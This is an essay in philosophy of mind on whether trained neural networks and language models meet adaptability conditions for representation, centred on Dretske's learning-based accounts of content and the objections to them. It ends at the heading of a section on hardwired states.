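# Do trained neural networks meet philosophers' adaptability conditions for representation?

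## Indicators, representations and trained networks

In the philosophy of mind, a representation is an internal state that is about something and can be right or wrong about it. A belief that it is raining, for example, is about the weather, and it is false on a dry day. Philosophers have tried for decades to explain what gives a physical state this property without assuming a mind that interprets it. Some propose adaptability conditions, which require that the state acquired its role in behaviour through the individual's own experience, or that the behaviour it guides can change when circumstances change. These conditions arose in discussions of animals and simple machines, and they are hard to apply to artificial neural networks because a network acquires its abilities in training and then usually stops changing.

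The first of four example systems is a thermostat, which contains a strip of two bonded metals that bends as the room cools until it closes a circuit and starts the furnace. The second is a frog's visual system, which responds to small, dark, moving objects. The frog darts out its tongue at them without having to learn to do so. The third is a laboratory rat that learns to press a bar for food when a light comes on, and some state of its brain tracks the light. The fourth is a neural network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The network never received a picture of the board. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) reports that Li's team could still recover the position of the pieces with an error rate of 1.7%, using probes, which are small classifiers that take the network's internal values as input.

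All four systems have inner states that track something. The frog's and the thermostat's states are hardwired: evolution fixed the role of the frog's state in its behaviour, and a designer fixed the role of the thermostat's. The rat's state is learned. Which of the four systems represent anything?

### Indication

Tracking alone is very common. The rings in a trunk indicate the age of the tree, smoke indicates fire, and the bend of the metal strip indicates the temperature of the room. In each case two things reliably occur together, and not by coincidence. The philosopher Fred Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gave the relation an exact form. A signal r carries the information that s is F when

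P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k stands for whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if the reading makes it certain that there is some. The dependence must also be lawful. A thermometer carries information about its own room and none about the room next door, even if both are at 72°F, because the reading would have been the same had the other room been colder.

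Dretske requires certainty partly because signals can form chains. Suppose a signal carried the information that A whenever it made A at least 90% probable. If B made A 91% probable and C made B 91% probable, C might still make A less than 90% probable, so the information would be lost even though each link met the threshold. Dretske also ties information to knowledge, and someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red and 6 white balls does not know that it is red.

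Later writers often settle for less. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, asks only for mutual information, the amount by which one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. A state that matches the outcome of a fair coin toss nine times in ten carries about 0.53 bits of information about the toss, out of a possible 1 bit. Any amount above zero meets Yetman's requirement. This looser standard is the practical one for networks, because their internal states rarely correlate perfectly with anything. A probe that errs 1.7% of the time is enough to establish a reliable connection, but not indication in Dretske's strict sense.

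### Error and function

Indication leaves no room for mistakes on either standard. Nothing can carry the information that there is petrol in an empty tank, and Dretske compares false information to a decoy duck, which is not a kind of duck. Under the looser definition, if the gauge reads "half full" one time in a hundred with the tank empty, the correlation is weaker, but nothing in it makes that reading an error. Meaning, by contrast, allows for mistakes. Adams (2003), in *The Informational Turn in Philosophy*, points out that smoke in a forest carries the information that there is fire, whereas the word "smoke" still means smoke when the person shouting it is lying or mistaken.

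The difficulty grows when we ask what a state represents. On the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* challenges this theory with the case of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. Because paper has now caused the state, the theory implies that the state represents cats or crumpled paper, so the observer was not wrong. The same reasoning turns every apparent mistake into a correct representation. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the resulting content. Requiring causes to be reliable does not by itself solve the problem. Crumpled paper in general may be an unreliable cause of the state, but paper of that shape, in that light, at the edge of vision would cause it every time.

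The usual solution is to ask what the state is for, because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. A pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin even when damage prevents it from secreting any. Most philosophers who take this approach explain a thing's function by its history. On Karen Neander's definition, roughly, a part of an organism has the function of doing what earlier parts of that type did to help the organism's ancestors survive and reproduce, provided that this is why natural selection favoured the genes behind it. Functions of this kind are called selected or etiological functions. Teleosemantics is the family of theories on which what a state represents depends on its function. In Dretske's *Aspects of Cognitive Representation* (1984), a representational system is any system whose function is to indicate how things stand with something else. If the observer's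 state has the function of indicating cats, then it failed to perform that function when the paper caused it, and it misrepresented the paper as a cat.

The four systems would get their functions from different sources. The thermostat's designer gave the strip its function, and natural selection gave the frog's visual cells theirs. In the rat, an internal state already indicated the light, and conditioning gave that state control over pressing the bar, which Dretske describes as recruitment. The Othello network is harder to classify. People chose its training task, but nobody chose what any particular internal value should indicate, and the network has no biological ancestors. Several philosophers extend selected functions beyond evolution. According to the 2022 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, David Papineau and Dretske appeal to learning, and Justin Garson would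 count any process that retains some items rather than others, including selection among connections in a brain. Whether training a network also counts is disputed.

Tying content to history also creates a problem. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, assembling an exact physical copy of a living person. The copy would behave just as the person does, but a strictly historical theory gives its states no content because it has no past. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, think the case is directly relevant to language models, which are highly organised and did not evolve. They cite Nicholas Shea's answer that the copy begins without settled content but can acquire it by interacting with its surroundings, learning from feedback and developing stable patterns of success and failure.

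Function alone also doesn't settle exactly what a state represents. In *Building Belief*, Stich (1990) considers the rat when the experimenter closes a switch that turns on a light and connects the bar to the food dispenser. The rat's internal state then indicates that the light is on, that the switch is closed, that the experimenter is in the lab, that the city's power grid is working and that pressing the bar will now produce food. Stich is willing to rule out the power grid but finds no principle for choosing between the light and the food, and Dretske had offered no analysis of function that would supply one. Similarly, the frog's state means that frog food is present on Ruth Millikan's theory, because its ancestors gained food by snapping, but one could also say it means that something small, dark and moving is present.

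Stich infers that the idea of misrepresentation is threatened, since if it is unclear what a state represents, it may also be unclear whether the state is wrong. This seems too strong, because if the rat's state occurs when there is no light, no closed switch and no food available, it is wrong on every reading that Stich does not rule out. The problem arises only when the state is wrong on some readings but not others, although there are many such cases.

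### Derived and original content

Some things, such as encyclopedias, have content only because people use them as tools and give it to them. Philosophers call this derived content and contrast it with original content, which a state has in its own right. According to Papineau's *Teleosemantics*, the standard reason for believing in original content is that if every state got its meaning from a further state that interpreted it, the interpreting would never end. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, tests the contrast on a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. Someone ships it to Panama, where the quarter-balboa is a coin of the same size, weight and metal. Once its new owners have chosen it to detect quarter-balboas, the state that used to mean "US quarter" means "quarter-balboa", and an American quarter counts as a fake coin, though nothing inside the machine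 has changed. Dennett expects Fodor, John Searle and Dretske to agree about the machine but to insist that human minds are different, because there is a deeper fact about what a person's thought means. Dennett denies that there is such a fact and applies the same rules of interpretation to people.

The adaptability conditions are mostly proposals about original content. This is easy to forget with language models, because readers would find meaning in a model's text whether or not the network's inner states had any. Even a good argument that the words have meaning would not show that those states do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses Grindrod's argument, based on Millikan's theory of language, that a model's words have content of their own. The overview replies that even if the argument is correct, it does not justify attributing mental properties to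 the model.

### Training a network

An artificial neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. In the basic design that Duede (2023) describes in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, units stand in layers, and each unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer before it:

a = g(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ).

The w's are the weights, which stay the same from one input to the next unless training changes them. The a's are activations, which the network computes afresh for each input. The function g is a simple fixed one, such as replacing negative sums with zero. Researchers looking for representations in a network usually examine patterns of activation, but the weights determine which patterns arise and what effect they have.

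Training requires a loss, a number that measures how bad the network's output was. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w,

where L is the loss and η sets the size of the step.

Training a large language model begins with pretraining, where the task is to predict the next word of a text (strictly, the next word or fragment of a word). The model gives each possible next word a probability, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement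 learning, the model produces an output, a person or a program scores it, and the training algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable, so the model doesn't need a correct answer to copy.

Developers usually update a network's weights only during training and hold them constant in use. *SoftModel* (2026), which proposes a network that keeps growing while in use, describes this practice as nearly universal. The activations still vary with the input, so a fact in the prompt can change what a model does without changing its weights. This is known as in-context learning. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares it with training the same fact into the weights.

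### "Representation" in machine learning

The philosophical question remains open even though machine-learning researchers routinely describe networks as having representations. Landau and Keren explain that a representation in the engineering sense is an internal encoding of data that a model can use for some operation. The philosopher William Ramsey complained in 2017 that almost any causal step between a network's input and its output qualifies. Duede prefers the neutral phrase "learned transformation" for the same thing. When researchers report that a network "has learned a representation" of the Othello board, they may therefore have shown only that its activations are indicators of the board.

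Sometimes it may establish less. Landau and Keren cite a 2026 proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of chance correlations between activations and outside properties grows as models get larger. When Gröger's team corrected for this, many of the similarities that earlier researchers had found between the inner states of different models disappeared.

Yetman offers a stricter test, meant to be sufficient for representation but perhaps not necessary. The state must carry information about some feature, and the system must be able to use that information to behave towards the feature in a way that holds up under small disturbances. The state must also play a causal part in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Yetman argues that language models sometimes pass. However, the test does not specify how the state must have acquired its role, so a philosopher who thinks that learning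 is essential could accept all of Yetman's evidence and still not call the state a representation.

### The four adaptability conditions

The extra demands fall into four groups. They have no settled names in the literature, but the following labels will do:

- Origin condition: the state got its role in behaviour through learning.
- New-cue condition: the system can learn new ways of detecting the same thing.
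- Revision condition: the behaviour would change if the state stopped carrying its information.
- Flexible-use condition: the state can guide different actions as goals and situations vary.

Different philosophers defend different adaptability conditions. In 1986, Dretske proposed the new-cue condition as a requirement on any state with definite content. By 1988, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he seems to have dropped it as a general requirement, while still holding that learning is necessary for the kind of content that can explain behaviour. Millikan's theory requires neither the new-cue condition nor learning, since natural selection is enough to give the frog's state its function.

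A system can also meet one condition and fail another. An inborn alarm state that sends an animal up a tree, into a burrow or nowhere, depending on the predator and the animal's hunger, would meet the flexible-use condition but fail the origin condition. A rat that learned to press the bar and then lost all capacity to unlearn it would meet the origin condition but could fail the revision condition, because it would keep pressing after the light no longer meant anything. A network whose weights no longer change may be in a similar position, unless changes in its activations are enough to meet the revision condition.

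## Dretske's two reasons for requiring learning

Fred Dretske gave two arguments that learning matters to representation, one about content and one about explanation. The first, in the 1986 paper "Misrepresentation", is that unless a creature can learn, nothing settles whether its inner state is about a distant thing or only about the nearby signs of that thing. The second, in the 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, is that the meaning of a state helps to explain what an animal does only if the animal learned to do it. Both arguments rely on conditioning, but they support different adaptability conditions and face different objections.

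### The magnetic bacteria

Some ocean bacteria need surroundings with very little oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them, called magnetosomes, pull them towards magnetic north, which steers them down into sediment where oxygen is scarce. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards instead, and they die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske was looking for "nature's way of making a mistake", and this seems to be an example. If the magnets have the function of indicating oxygen-free sediment, they fail to perform it beside the bar magnet, and the bacteria misrepresent where the sediment is.

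Dretske noticed, however, that the magnets' function could also be described as indicating local magnetic north, which they still do beside the bar magnet. On that description they make no mistake, even though they lead the bacteria to a bad place. Evolution doesn't settle which description is right, because the magnets helped earlier bacteria by indicating oxygen-free sediment, and they indicated the sediment by indicating local magnetic north. Selection for one was therefore also selection for the other.

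Philosophers call this the problem of distal content. A distal feature, such as the sediment, is far back in the chain of causes that leads to an inner state, while a proximal feature, such as the magnetic field around the bacterium, is close to that state. It might not matter much if magnetosomes turned out to represent nothing. But when a person sees a chair across the room, their inner state also carries information about the light coming from the chair and the pattern of firing in the retina. The person plainly represents the chair, since otherwise there would be no point in walking over to sit on it. A theory based on indication has to explain why the person's state represents the chair rather than the light or the retinal firing.

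More sensors don't solve the problem. Suppose the bacteria could also find the sediment with a light sensor, because it is dark down there. Their inner state would then occur in response to either cue, and one could say that it represents "local magnetic north or reduced light". A creature with n cues for the same distal feature gives us the longer disjunction

p₁ or p₂ or … or pₙ,

and whenever one of the cues is present without the distal feature, the state will still be correct on this reading. As long as the list of cues is fixed, the possibility of error depends on which description we choose.

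Dretske's solution was to require a creature whose list is not fixed. Imagine an animal that at first recognises a predator only by its smell. It then learns to recognise the predator's call, and later its tracks, and each new cue produces the same inner state. The proximal reading has to change every time:

- at first: smell
- later: smell or call
- later still: smell or call or tracks

The predator stays the same while the animal learns new cues for it. Dretske argued that if the animal can keep adding cues without limit, there is no finite, unchanging disjunction of cues that the state could have the function of indicating. That leaves the distal feature, the predator, as the only candidate. The proposal also has some intuitive appeal, because it would be odd to say that the state represented something different each time the animal found a new way of detecting the predator.

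This is the new-cue condition, which differs from the origin condition. Dretske supposed that conditioning gives the state its role, but the argument depends on the creature's ability to keep learning. An animal born with an alarm state could meet the new-cue condition if it could connect any number of new cues to that state, even though it never had to learn to run when the state occurred. An animal that learned one cue but could never learn another would be no better off than the bacteria.

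### When does the learning stop?

Barry Loewer objected in 1987 that conditioning ends when an animal dies, so a complete list of the cues it acquired exists after all. One could then say that the animal's state had the function of indicating the items on that list. Loewer suggested that Dretske might count the cues an animal could have acquired as well as those it did, but he was unsure whether this would work.

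The reply seems to work for most animals, provided that "possibly" covers only what is open to the creature as it actually is, since even a bacterium could acquire new sensors with enough rebuilding. A rat that dies young could have learned many more cues for food with the brain it had. Death ended its learning, but its abilities never limited it to a closed list while it was alive. The reply is much weaker for a creature that loses the ability to learn and goes on living, because its list is then closed. One would have to say either that the creature's state keeps a content fixed by an ability it no longer has, or that the content becomes as indefinite as the bacterium's.

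Jerry Fodor objected to the line Dretske draws between learning and using what one has learned. Dretske needs this line because his strict definition of indication requires certainty. While an animal is learning to use a state as an indicator of food, the state must not occur without food, or it would not indicate food and conditioning could not recruit it to do so. Mistakes can begin only after the learning ends. Dennett reports that Fodor asked whether a whistle blows at the end of the practice session to mark the beginning of "playing for keeps".

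Whether a state is mistaken can depend on when the learning period ends. Suppose a rat is learning to press a bar when a lamp comes on, and in its tenth session a flash of reflected sunlight produces the same inner state as the lamp. If the learning period ended after the ninth session, the state is mistaken. If it continues to the twentieth, sunlight is among the things that produced the state during learning, so the state may indicate only "lamp or sunlight" and be correct. Dretske could answer that many real boundaries are vague, such as the end of childhood. But a vague boundary would leave the content vague in cases close to it, and the 1986 argument was meant to make content definite.

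The argument also has an internal tension, because only creatures that can always learn new cues are able to misrepresent, and for these creatures the learning period never clearly ends. It might help to date the period separately for each cue, so that the rat could have finished learning about the light while still learning about a buzzer. But we would still have to decide whether the sunlight produced an error or was the first trial of a new cue. Slater (1990), in *Naturalizing Semantics*, also concludes that Dretske's appeal to learning does not establish that misrepresentation is possible.

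A further objection is that the requirement rules out too much. Many animals seem to be born with perceptual systems that represent their surroundings, and some psychologists believe that people have a few inborn concepts. In a letter that Dennett quotes, Dretske accepted this consequence and denied that any concepts or beliefs are innate. His reason was that we cite beliefs and desires to explain patterns of behaviour that an individual acquired during its life. This is already the second argument, which doesn't involve disjunctions, and by 1988 it was the only one that Dretske still relied on. The bacteria's problem then returns for every inborn state, since learning can no longer solve it.

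### Triggering and structuring causes

*Explaining Behavior* begins with a worry about why people do what they do. Suppose someone walks from the living room to the kitchen. The ordinary explanation is that they wanted a drink and believed there was still a beer in the fridge. But their legs moved because their muscles contracted, and their muscles contracted because of electrical impulses from the nervous system. If biologists can explain all of this without mentioning what any brain state means, the belief about the beer seems to have nothing left to explain.

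Dretske's reply depends on an unusual view of behaviour, which Lockery and Stich set out in detail in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (1989). If an experimenter lifts a rat's paw, the paw moves but the rat has not done anything. When the rat presses a bar, the movement has a cause inside the rat. Dretske therefore identified behaviour with the process in which an internal state C causes a bodily movement M, not the movement alone.

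Such a process has two kinds of cause. The triggering cause is whatever set the process off on this occasion, and the structuring cause is whatever made the system such that C produces M rather than some other movement. Lockery and Stich illustrate the difference with a friend's house in which the garage door opens by itself as the day gets warmer. The triggering cause is the rise in temperature, which bent the metal strip in a thermostat, closed a circuit and started the motor. A visitor who knew all this might still wonder why anyone would connect a thermostat to a garage door. More detail about the circuit wouldn't reveal whether the friend found that an open garage cools the house, wanted to let the dog out in warm weather, or did it as a joke.

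The two kinds of cause are compatible. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, notes that the structuring cause is the triggering cause of something earlier, the wiring, which the later process needs. Neuroscience can therefore fully explain how C makes the muscles move today without explaining why C has that effect. Dretske proposes that meaning helps explain why.

### How the rat's state gets its job

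At the start of its training, the rat can already see the light. Some state C of its brain occurs when and only when the light is on, so C indicates the light. Several states probably do, but none of them makes the rat press the bar.

The rat gets food only if it presses the bar while the light is on, which it eventually does by chance. Over many trials, C gains control over the pressing movement M, so that when the light comes on, C occurs and causes the rat to press.

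Conditioning gave this control to C, rather than to a state that occurs when the cage is cold or when the rat hears a noise, because C indicated the light and pressing brought food only when the light was on. If the food had not depended on the light, conditioning would not have connected C to M. What C indicated is therefore part of the structuring cause of the rat's behaviour. On Dretske's account, C now acquires the function of indicating the light, and with it "a genuine meaning". It is a representation and can be wrong, for instance if a fault in the rat's visual system produces C in the dark.

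Dretske also regarded C as a simple belief, or proto-belief, following Frank Ramsey's description of beliefs as maps by which we steer. Ludwig explains that, in this account, the rat's basic desire for food is its tendency to form a connection between an indicator and a movement when the movement brings food. The desire helps explain why a connection formed at all, and the belief helps explain why this particular one formed.

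A thermostat has a structuring cause of a similar kind, since an engineer connected the metal strip to the furnace because the strip indicates temperature. However, that explanation passes through the engineer's own beliefs and aims, and these are the sort of thing that Dretske was trying to explain. Nobody has to think about what C indicates for conditioning to take place in the rat. (The experimenter who set up the cage did think about it, but a wild rat could learn a similar lesson from a pattern that nobody arranged.)

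### Warning colours and harmless mimics

The account so far doesn't explain why evolution could not play the same part as learning. Natural selection also connects indicators to movements because of what they indicate. Dretske's answer involves predators and the bright colours that warn them that some prey animals are poisonous or can sting. Ganson restates this answer with two examples in *A role for representations in inflexible behavior*.

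Poison dart frogs can be so deadly that a predator has no chance to learn from experience. Natural selection instead favours predators that are born with an aversion to the frogs' colours. Suppose that a group of these predators becomes isolated where the only animals with such colours are harmless mimics. The predators' visual state no longer carries the information that the prey is dangerous, but they still avoid the prey because their wiring has not changed. Dretske inferred that the information does not explain the behaviour, since the behaviour is the same without it.

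The other example is a predator that learned from painful encounters to leave bees and wasps alone. If every striped insect nearby became harmless, avoiding them would no longer benefit the predator, and it would usually start eating them eventually. Its behaviour depends on what the stripes indicate. Dretske wrote that only in cases like this do we find information itself, rather than the structures that carry it, "being put to work in the production and control of behavior".

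The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because a predator that always avoids striped insects will never find out that they have become harmless. Its learned avoidance fades only if it sometimes attacks one anyway, through hunger or by accident, or learns from others. Each unrewarded press, by contrast, gives the bar-pressing rat evidence that the light no longer signals a reward. So whether a learned response would change depends on how the animal samples its surroundings as well as on its ability to learn.

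It may also be worth explaining why the behaviour succeeds, not just why it occurs. Ganson argues that the information still explains why inborn avoidance succeeds when it does, which is a reason to allow representations in inflexible behaviour.

### Two readings of the argument

The rat example and the mimicry example seem to make the same point, but they support different claims. With F for the feature that C indicates, the claims are:

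- Historical reading: C causes M now because C indicated F while the animal was learning.
- Counterfactual reading: if C stopped indicating F, C would in time stop causing M.

The account of recruitment supports the historical reading, because it explains the present wiring by what C indicated in the past. The mimicry argument needs the counterfactual reading, because it concerns what the predators would do if the information disappeared. When applied to the individual's own past, the historical reading amounts to the origin condition, and the counterfactual reading amounts to the revision condition.

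Ingrained habits separate the historical and counterfactual readings, much like the earlier case of a rat that can no longer unlearn its pressing. Ganson mentions in a footnote that once an animal has formed a habit, the response continues without further reward. A rat with such a habit satisfies the historical reading but fails the counterfactual one, because it would keep responding even if the information were lost. The inborn aversion would persist in the same way. If Dretske excludes the isolated predators because they would carry on regardless, then to be consistent he must also exclude the habitual rat, even though it learned its response.

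Even ordinary learned behaviour fails the counterfactual test if it must change as soon as a sign's meaning does. In *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen*, Beckermann describes a dog, Hasso, whose owner has always rung a bell when there is a full bowl in the kitchen. If the owner decides to ring the bell only when it is raining, the sound's objective meaning changes, but at the next ring Hasso will still run to the kitchen and may be surprised to find no food. Beckermann concludes that dogs and people respond directly to a sign, not to its meaning, and that how they respond depends on the meaning they have learned to associate with it.

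The counterfactual reading includes the words "in time" to accommodate Hasso, who will presumably stop running to the kitchen after enough disappointments. But those words weaken the contrast with evolution. Given enough generations, a lineage of predators surrounded by harmless mimics might also lose its inborn aversion, and Dennett argues that natural selection can do for a species whatever learning does for an individual. To keep the contrast, Dretske has to insist that the change take place within one animal's life. There is a reasonable case for this if the aim is to explain why this particular animal acts as it does, but the requirement is an extra premise that the mimicry example does not establish.

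### Can the past explain the present act?

The historical reading has problems of its own. According to Ludwig, the content of C arrives too late to explain anything. C acquires the function of indicating F only when it already causes M because it indicated F. So the fact that C has this function cannot be what brought the connection about. What did so was the earlier fact that C indicated F, at a time when C did not yet represent anything. If we replace "represents" with Dretske's own definition, the explanation "C causes M because C represents F" becomes roughly:

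C causes M because C causes some movement because it indicated F.

This is an awkward explanation of M, since it starts from the fact that C causes a movement, which is close to what it was meant to explain. One could reply that citing the content is a convenient way to refer to the real structuring cause in the past. Ludwig answers that we could then just cite the past indication directly. He seems right about this, and if so, Dretske showed more clearly that indication has a role than that representation does. A defender could still say that the word "belief" is useful because it covers both the state and the history that gave it control.

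Ludwig also appeals to intuition. If you became convinced that someone had existed for exactly five minutes, you would still explain that person's actions by citing beliefs and desires, despite there being almost no learning history. The example resembles Davidson's swamp copy, but here the issue is whether the person's reasons explain anything. It counts only against the historical reading. The counterfactual reading requires only the ability to adjust, and a five-minute-old adult with normal abilities would soon notice if a doorbell no longer meant a visitor and would stop going to the door. The habitual rat is the opposite case, since it has a learning history but cannot adjust.

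Another objection is that beliefs rarely lead to a single kind of movement. A person who believes that you have insulted them may do nothing, insult you in return, hit you or quietly plan to embarrass you, depending on their temper and what else they believe and want. If C once gained control over M but now produces a different movement M′, the history of its connection to M doesn't explain its connection to M′. The same is true of trained animals, as Beckermann's example of the dog Hasso shows. When the bell rings, Hasso may run to the kitchen from the sofa, turn round if he is already there, jump out of a window and come back in through the garden if the door is shut, or go on dozing if he isn't hungry.

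Dretske could say that learning recruits a state for a broader role, in which its effects depend on the animal's other states. Ludwig doubts that reward could do this. Reinforcement is a response to stimuli close to the animal, such as the taste of food, and it is unclear how reinforcement could give a state a role that depends on its connection with distant things. If Ludwig is right, the second argument faces the same problem that the bacteria raised. The more modest conclusion is that conditioning one movement to one light is too simple a model of how beliefs guide action, even if learning is part of the full explanation.

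### Conditioning in a sea slug

Dretske's account also assumes that the brain has identifiable states that indicate features of the environment, other states that control movements, and a process that connects the first to the second because of what the first indicate. Lockery and Stich compared these assumptions with the neuroscience of the 1980s. Researchers had long known of neurons that respond to particular stimuli and of regions whose stimulation produces particular movements, so the first two assumptions were safe, but the third was harder to support.

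In operant conditioning, a reward depends on what the animal does, as it does for the rat. Neuroscientists at the time knew very little about how this works. They knew more about classical conditioning, in which the reinforcing event follows a stimulus whatever the animal does, as meat powder followed the sound of a bell in Ivan Pavlov's experiments. Lockery and Stich argue that the difference is unimportant here, because in both kinds of conditioning many internal states could become connected to a movement, and the one that becomes connected is the one that indicates the stimulus correlated with reinforcement.

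Their main evidence comes from *Aplysia*, a sea slug with a simple nervous system. When something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout, the animal withdraws its gill. More than twenty sensory neurons detect touch on different parts of the siphon, and they connect directly to the motor neurons that withdraw the gill. A shock to the tail produces a much stronger withdrawal. In experiments from 1983, two teams activated one siphon neuron together with a tail shock and another without it. Afterwards, only the first neuron produced a larger gill response than before. Later work traced the change to the junction between the sensory neuron and the motor neuron, where a third cell that responds to the shock strengthens the connection.

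This is very close to Dretske's description. Each sensory neuron indicates touch on one part of the siphon, and the neuron that gains control over the gill is the one whose activity predicted the shock. Unlike a newly wired thermostat, though, the slug had the connection between the neuron and the gill from the beginning, and learning only made it stronger. Lockery and Stich reply that this doesn't matter, because Dretske needs to explain only why one connection grew stronger and the others did not, and what the neuron indicates is part of that explanation. If they are right, the same will hold for artificial networks, in which training also adjusts existing connections.

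The slug therefore supports the claim that recruitment is a real physical process, but it also shows how little recruitment requires. If a strengthened gill reflex is a proto-belief, then satisfying the origin condition is little evidence that an animal thinks or understands in any richer sense. Dretske was willing to say that human beliefs differ from such states mainly in being part of a much larger network, but Lockery and Stich were not.

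### Monarchs and viceroys

Lockery and Stich's objection uses one of Dretske's own examples. Monarch butterflies store a foul-tasting substance from the milkweed they eat. In the example, viceroy butterflies look like monarchs but are harmless. A bird has learned to avoid monarchs after eating several. It has also eaten a viceroy or two, and perhaps one monarch that had stored none of the substance, without ill effects. Some state C now makes the bird avoid any butterfly that looks like this. Does C represent foul-tasting monarchs, all monarchs, or monarchs and viceroys together?

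Dretske's rule is that C represents whichever feature explains why C gained control over the behaviour. The foul-tasting monarchs punished the bird, so by this rule C seems to represent them. Lockery and Stich then apply the same rule to a rat that gets food only some of the times it presses the bar with the light on. By analogy, the rat's state would represent only the flashes of light on which pressing brought food. This is hard to believe, because the rat can't distinguish these flashes from the others and presses just as readily for both, so surely it has learned about the light.

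The natural alternative is that C represents everything the animal can't tell apart. For the rat, this correctly gives all the flashes. For the bird, it gives both monarchs and viceroys, so the bird makes no mistake when it avoids a viceroy, which is the disjunction problem again. So this way of applying the account removes the possibility of error, while the other makes content implausibly narrow.

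The objection relies on a looser notion of indication than Dretske's official one. If viceroys also produce C, the probability of a monarch given C is less than 1, so in the strict sense C indicates only the larger class that includes both, not monarchs. A strict reader could therefore reject Lockery and Stich's claim that C indicates each of the three classes, but would then have to accept that avoiding a viceroy is not an error, which doesn't help Dretske.

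In later work Stich added a case that even the strict definition does not clearly settle. Birds of one species live all across a state. Viceroys are common at one end and gradually decrease to none at the other. C indicates "monarch or viceroy" at the first end and "monarch" at the other. When a bird somewhere in the middle avoids a very rare viceroy, it is unclear whether the bird has mistaken it for a monarch or has correctly detected a monarch or viceroy. The answer depends on how large an area counts as the bird's habitat, which the bird's own learning does not determine.

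These cases reflect a general difficulty in combining correlation with function. Selection can favour a state for indicating F only if the state did indicate F at some stage. Under the strict definition, the state must never have occurred without F in the place and period where selection was going on. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Fodor's doubt that this would happen often enough, given how readily mistakes occur later. Dretske allowed that indication may hold only under certain background conditions, which could exclude some early errors, but it is hard to specify those conditions without saying something like "when the animal is paying attention", which already assumes a mind. A definition that allowed imperfect correlation would fit real conditioning much better, but the rat on partial reward shows that there would then be many imperfect correlations and no rule for choosing among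 them.

Ruth Millikan objects that producing a correlation can't be a system's function. Any correlation between red things and a type of visual state holds across all the people who have that type of state, and one person's visual system can't have the function of making another person's work. Healthy eyes produce reliable states, but on Millikan's view the general reliability is a side effect, like the sound of a beating heart.

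These criticisms weaken the claim about representation more than the claim about explanation. Lockery and Stich still think that Dretske identified a useful pattern of explanation for animal behaviour. A full account of the nerves and muscles won't explain why one rat presses the bar when the light comes on and its identical twin does not. To explain the difference, we need to know what happened to each rat and what its internal states were correlated with at the time. We can accept this without deciding whether the rat's state represents the light, the food or anything at all.

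### What Dretske thought about machines

In his 1985 lecture to the American Philosophical Association, "Machines and the Mental", Dretske grouped animals with machines and contrasted both with people. His main example, which Beckermann quotes at length, is a dog that has learned to bark or wag its tail when it smells marijuana in luggage. When the dog wags its tail, the officer beside it comes to believe that there is marijuana in the bag, but Dretske denied that the dog believes this too. Some state of the dog's brain means that marijuana is present, and that state causes the tail to move, but "it isn't this content that wags the tail". A person who smells marijuana and wags a finger does so because of what the inner state means. Dretske held that machines are like the dog in that they respond to signs that have meaning, but not because of what those signs mean.

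Dretske used the example of a doorbell to show that meaning could make a difference to behaviour. The ringing means that someone is at the door because the two are correlated. A person who has been exposed to this correlation will process the sound differently from someone who has not, and Dretske took this to show that the meaning of the sign, not just the sign itself, helps to explain what the person does. Beckermann points out that by this standard Hasso also responds to meaning, since exposure to a correlation between the bell and the food changed what he does when he hears the bell. The sniffer dog should qualify too, because its training connected the smell of marijuana with a reward.

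*Explaining Behavior* (1988) removes the inconsistency by changing which systems are excluded. On its account, a rat that has learned to press a bar has a proto-belief whose meaning helps to explain its behaviour, and there is no longer any reason to exclude trained dogs. But it also becomes unclear why machines as such should be excluded. Unlike a thermostat, a machine might have internal states that got their roles from its own experience, as the rat's did, and the book's argument gives no reason to treat it differently because it is made of metal.

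Dretske accepted this in correspondence with Dennett, who had asked what to say about an imaginary robot. Its owner builds it to protect a capsule in which the owner will hibernate until 2401. The robot has to find energy, avoid dangers and make its own plans in circumstances that the owner can't foresee. Dretske replied, "I think we could (logically) create an artifact that acquired original intentionality", which is another name for original content. But he denied that an artifact could have such content when it was first created. However well the engineers predicted the robot's surroundings, the functions they gave its states would still come from the engineers. Its states could acquire functions of their own only after the robot had begun to learn from its environment, perhaps in its first days or years of service.

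The remark makes learning the decisive difference between the two kinds of machine, but it leaves open which of the two readings of the 1988 argument the robot must satisfy. A robot that learned for its first year and then lost the ability to learn would still have the right kind of past, but it would no longer adjust if its internal states stopped carrying their information. The remark also assumes that we can tell when building an artifact ends and its learning begins. This is easy for a robot that leaves the workshop complete, but much harder for a machine built by training.

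## Whether hardwired states can represent

Dretske requires an artifact to learn before it has content of its own, but animals also begin life with states whose roles they did not learn. If such states cannot have content, a frog represents nothing when it snaps at a fly, and neither does a newborn looking around a room. Many philosophers find this hard to accept, and some argue that evolution can give a state the same kind of function that learning can.

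### Trial and error in a species

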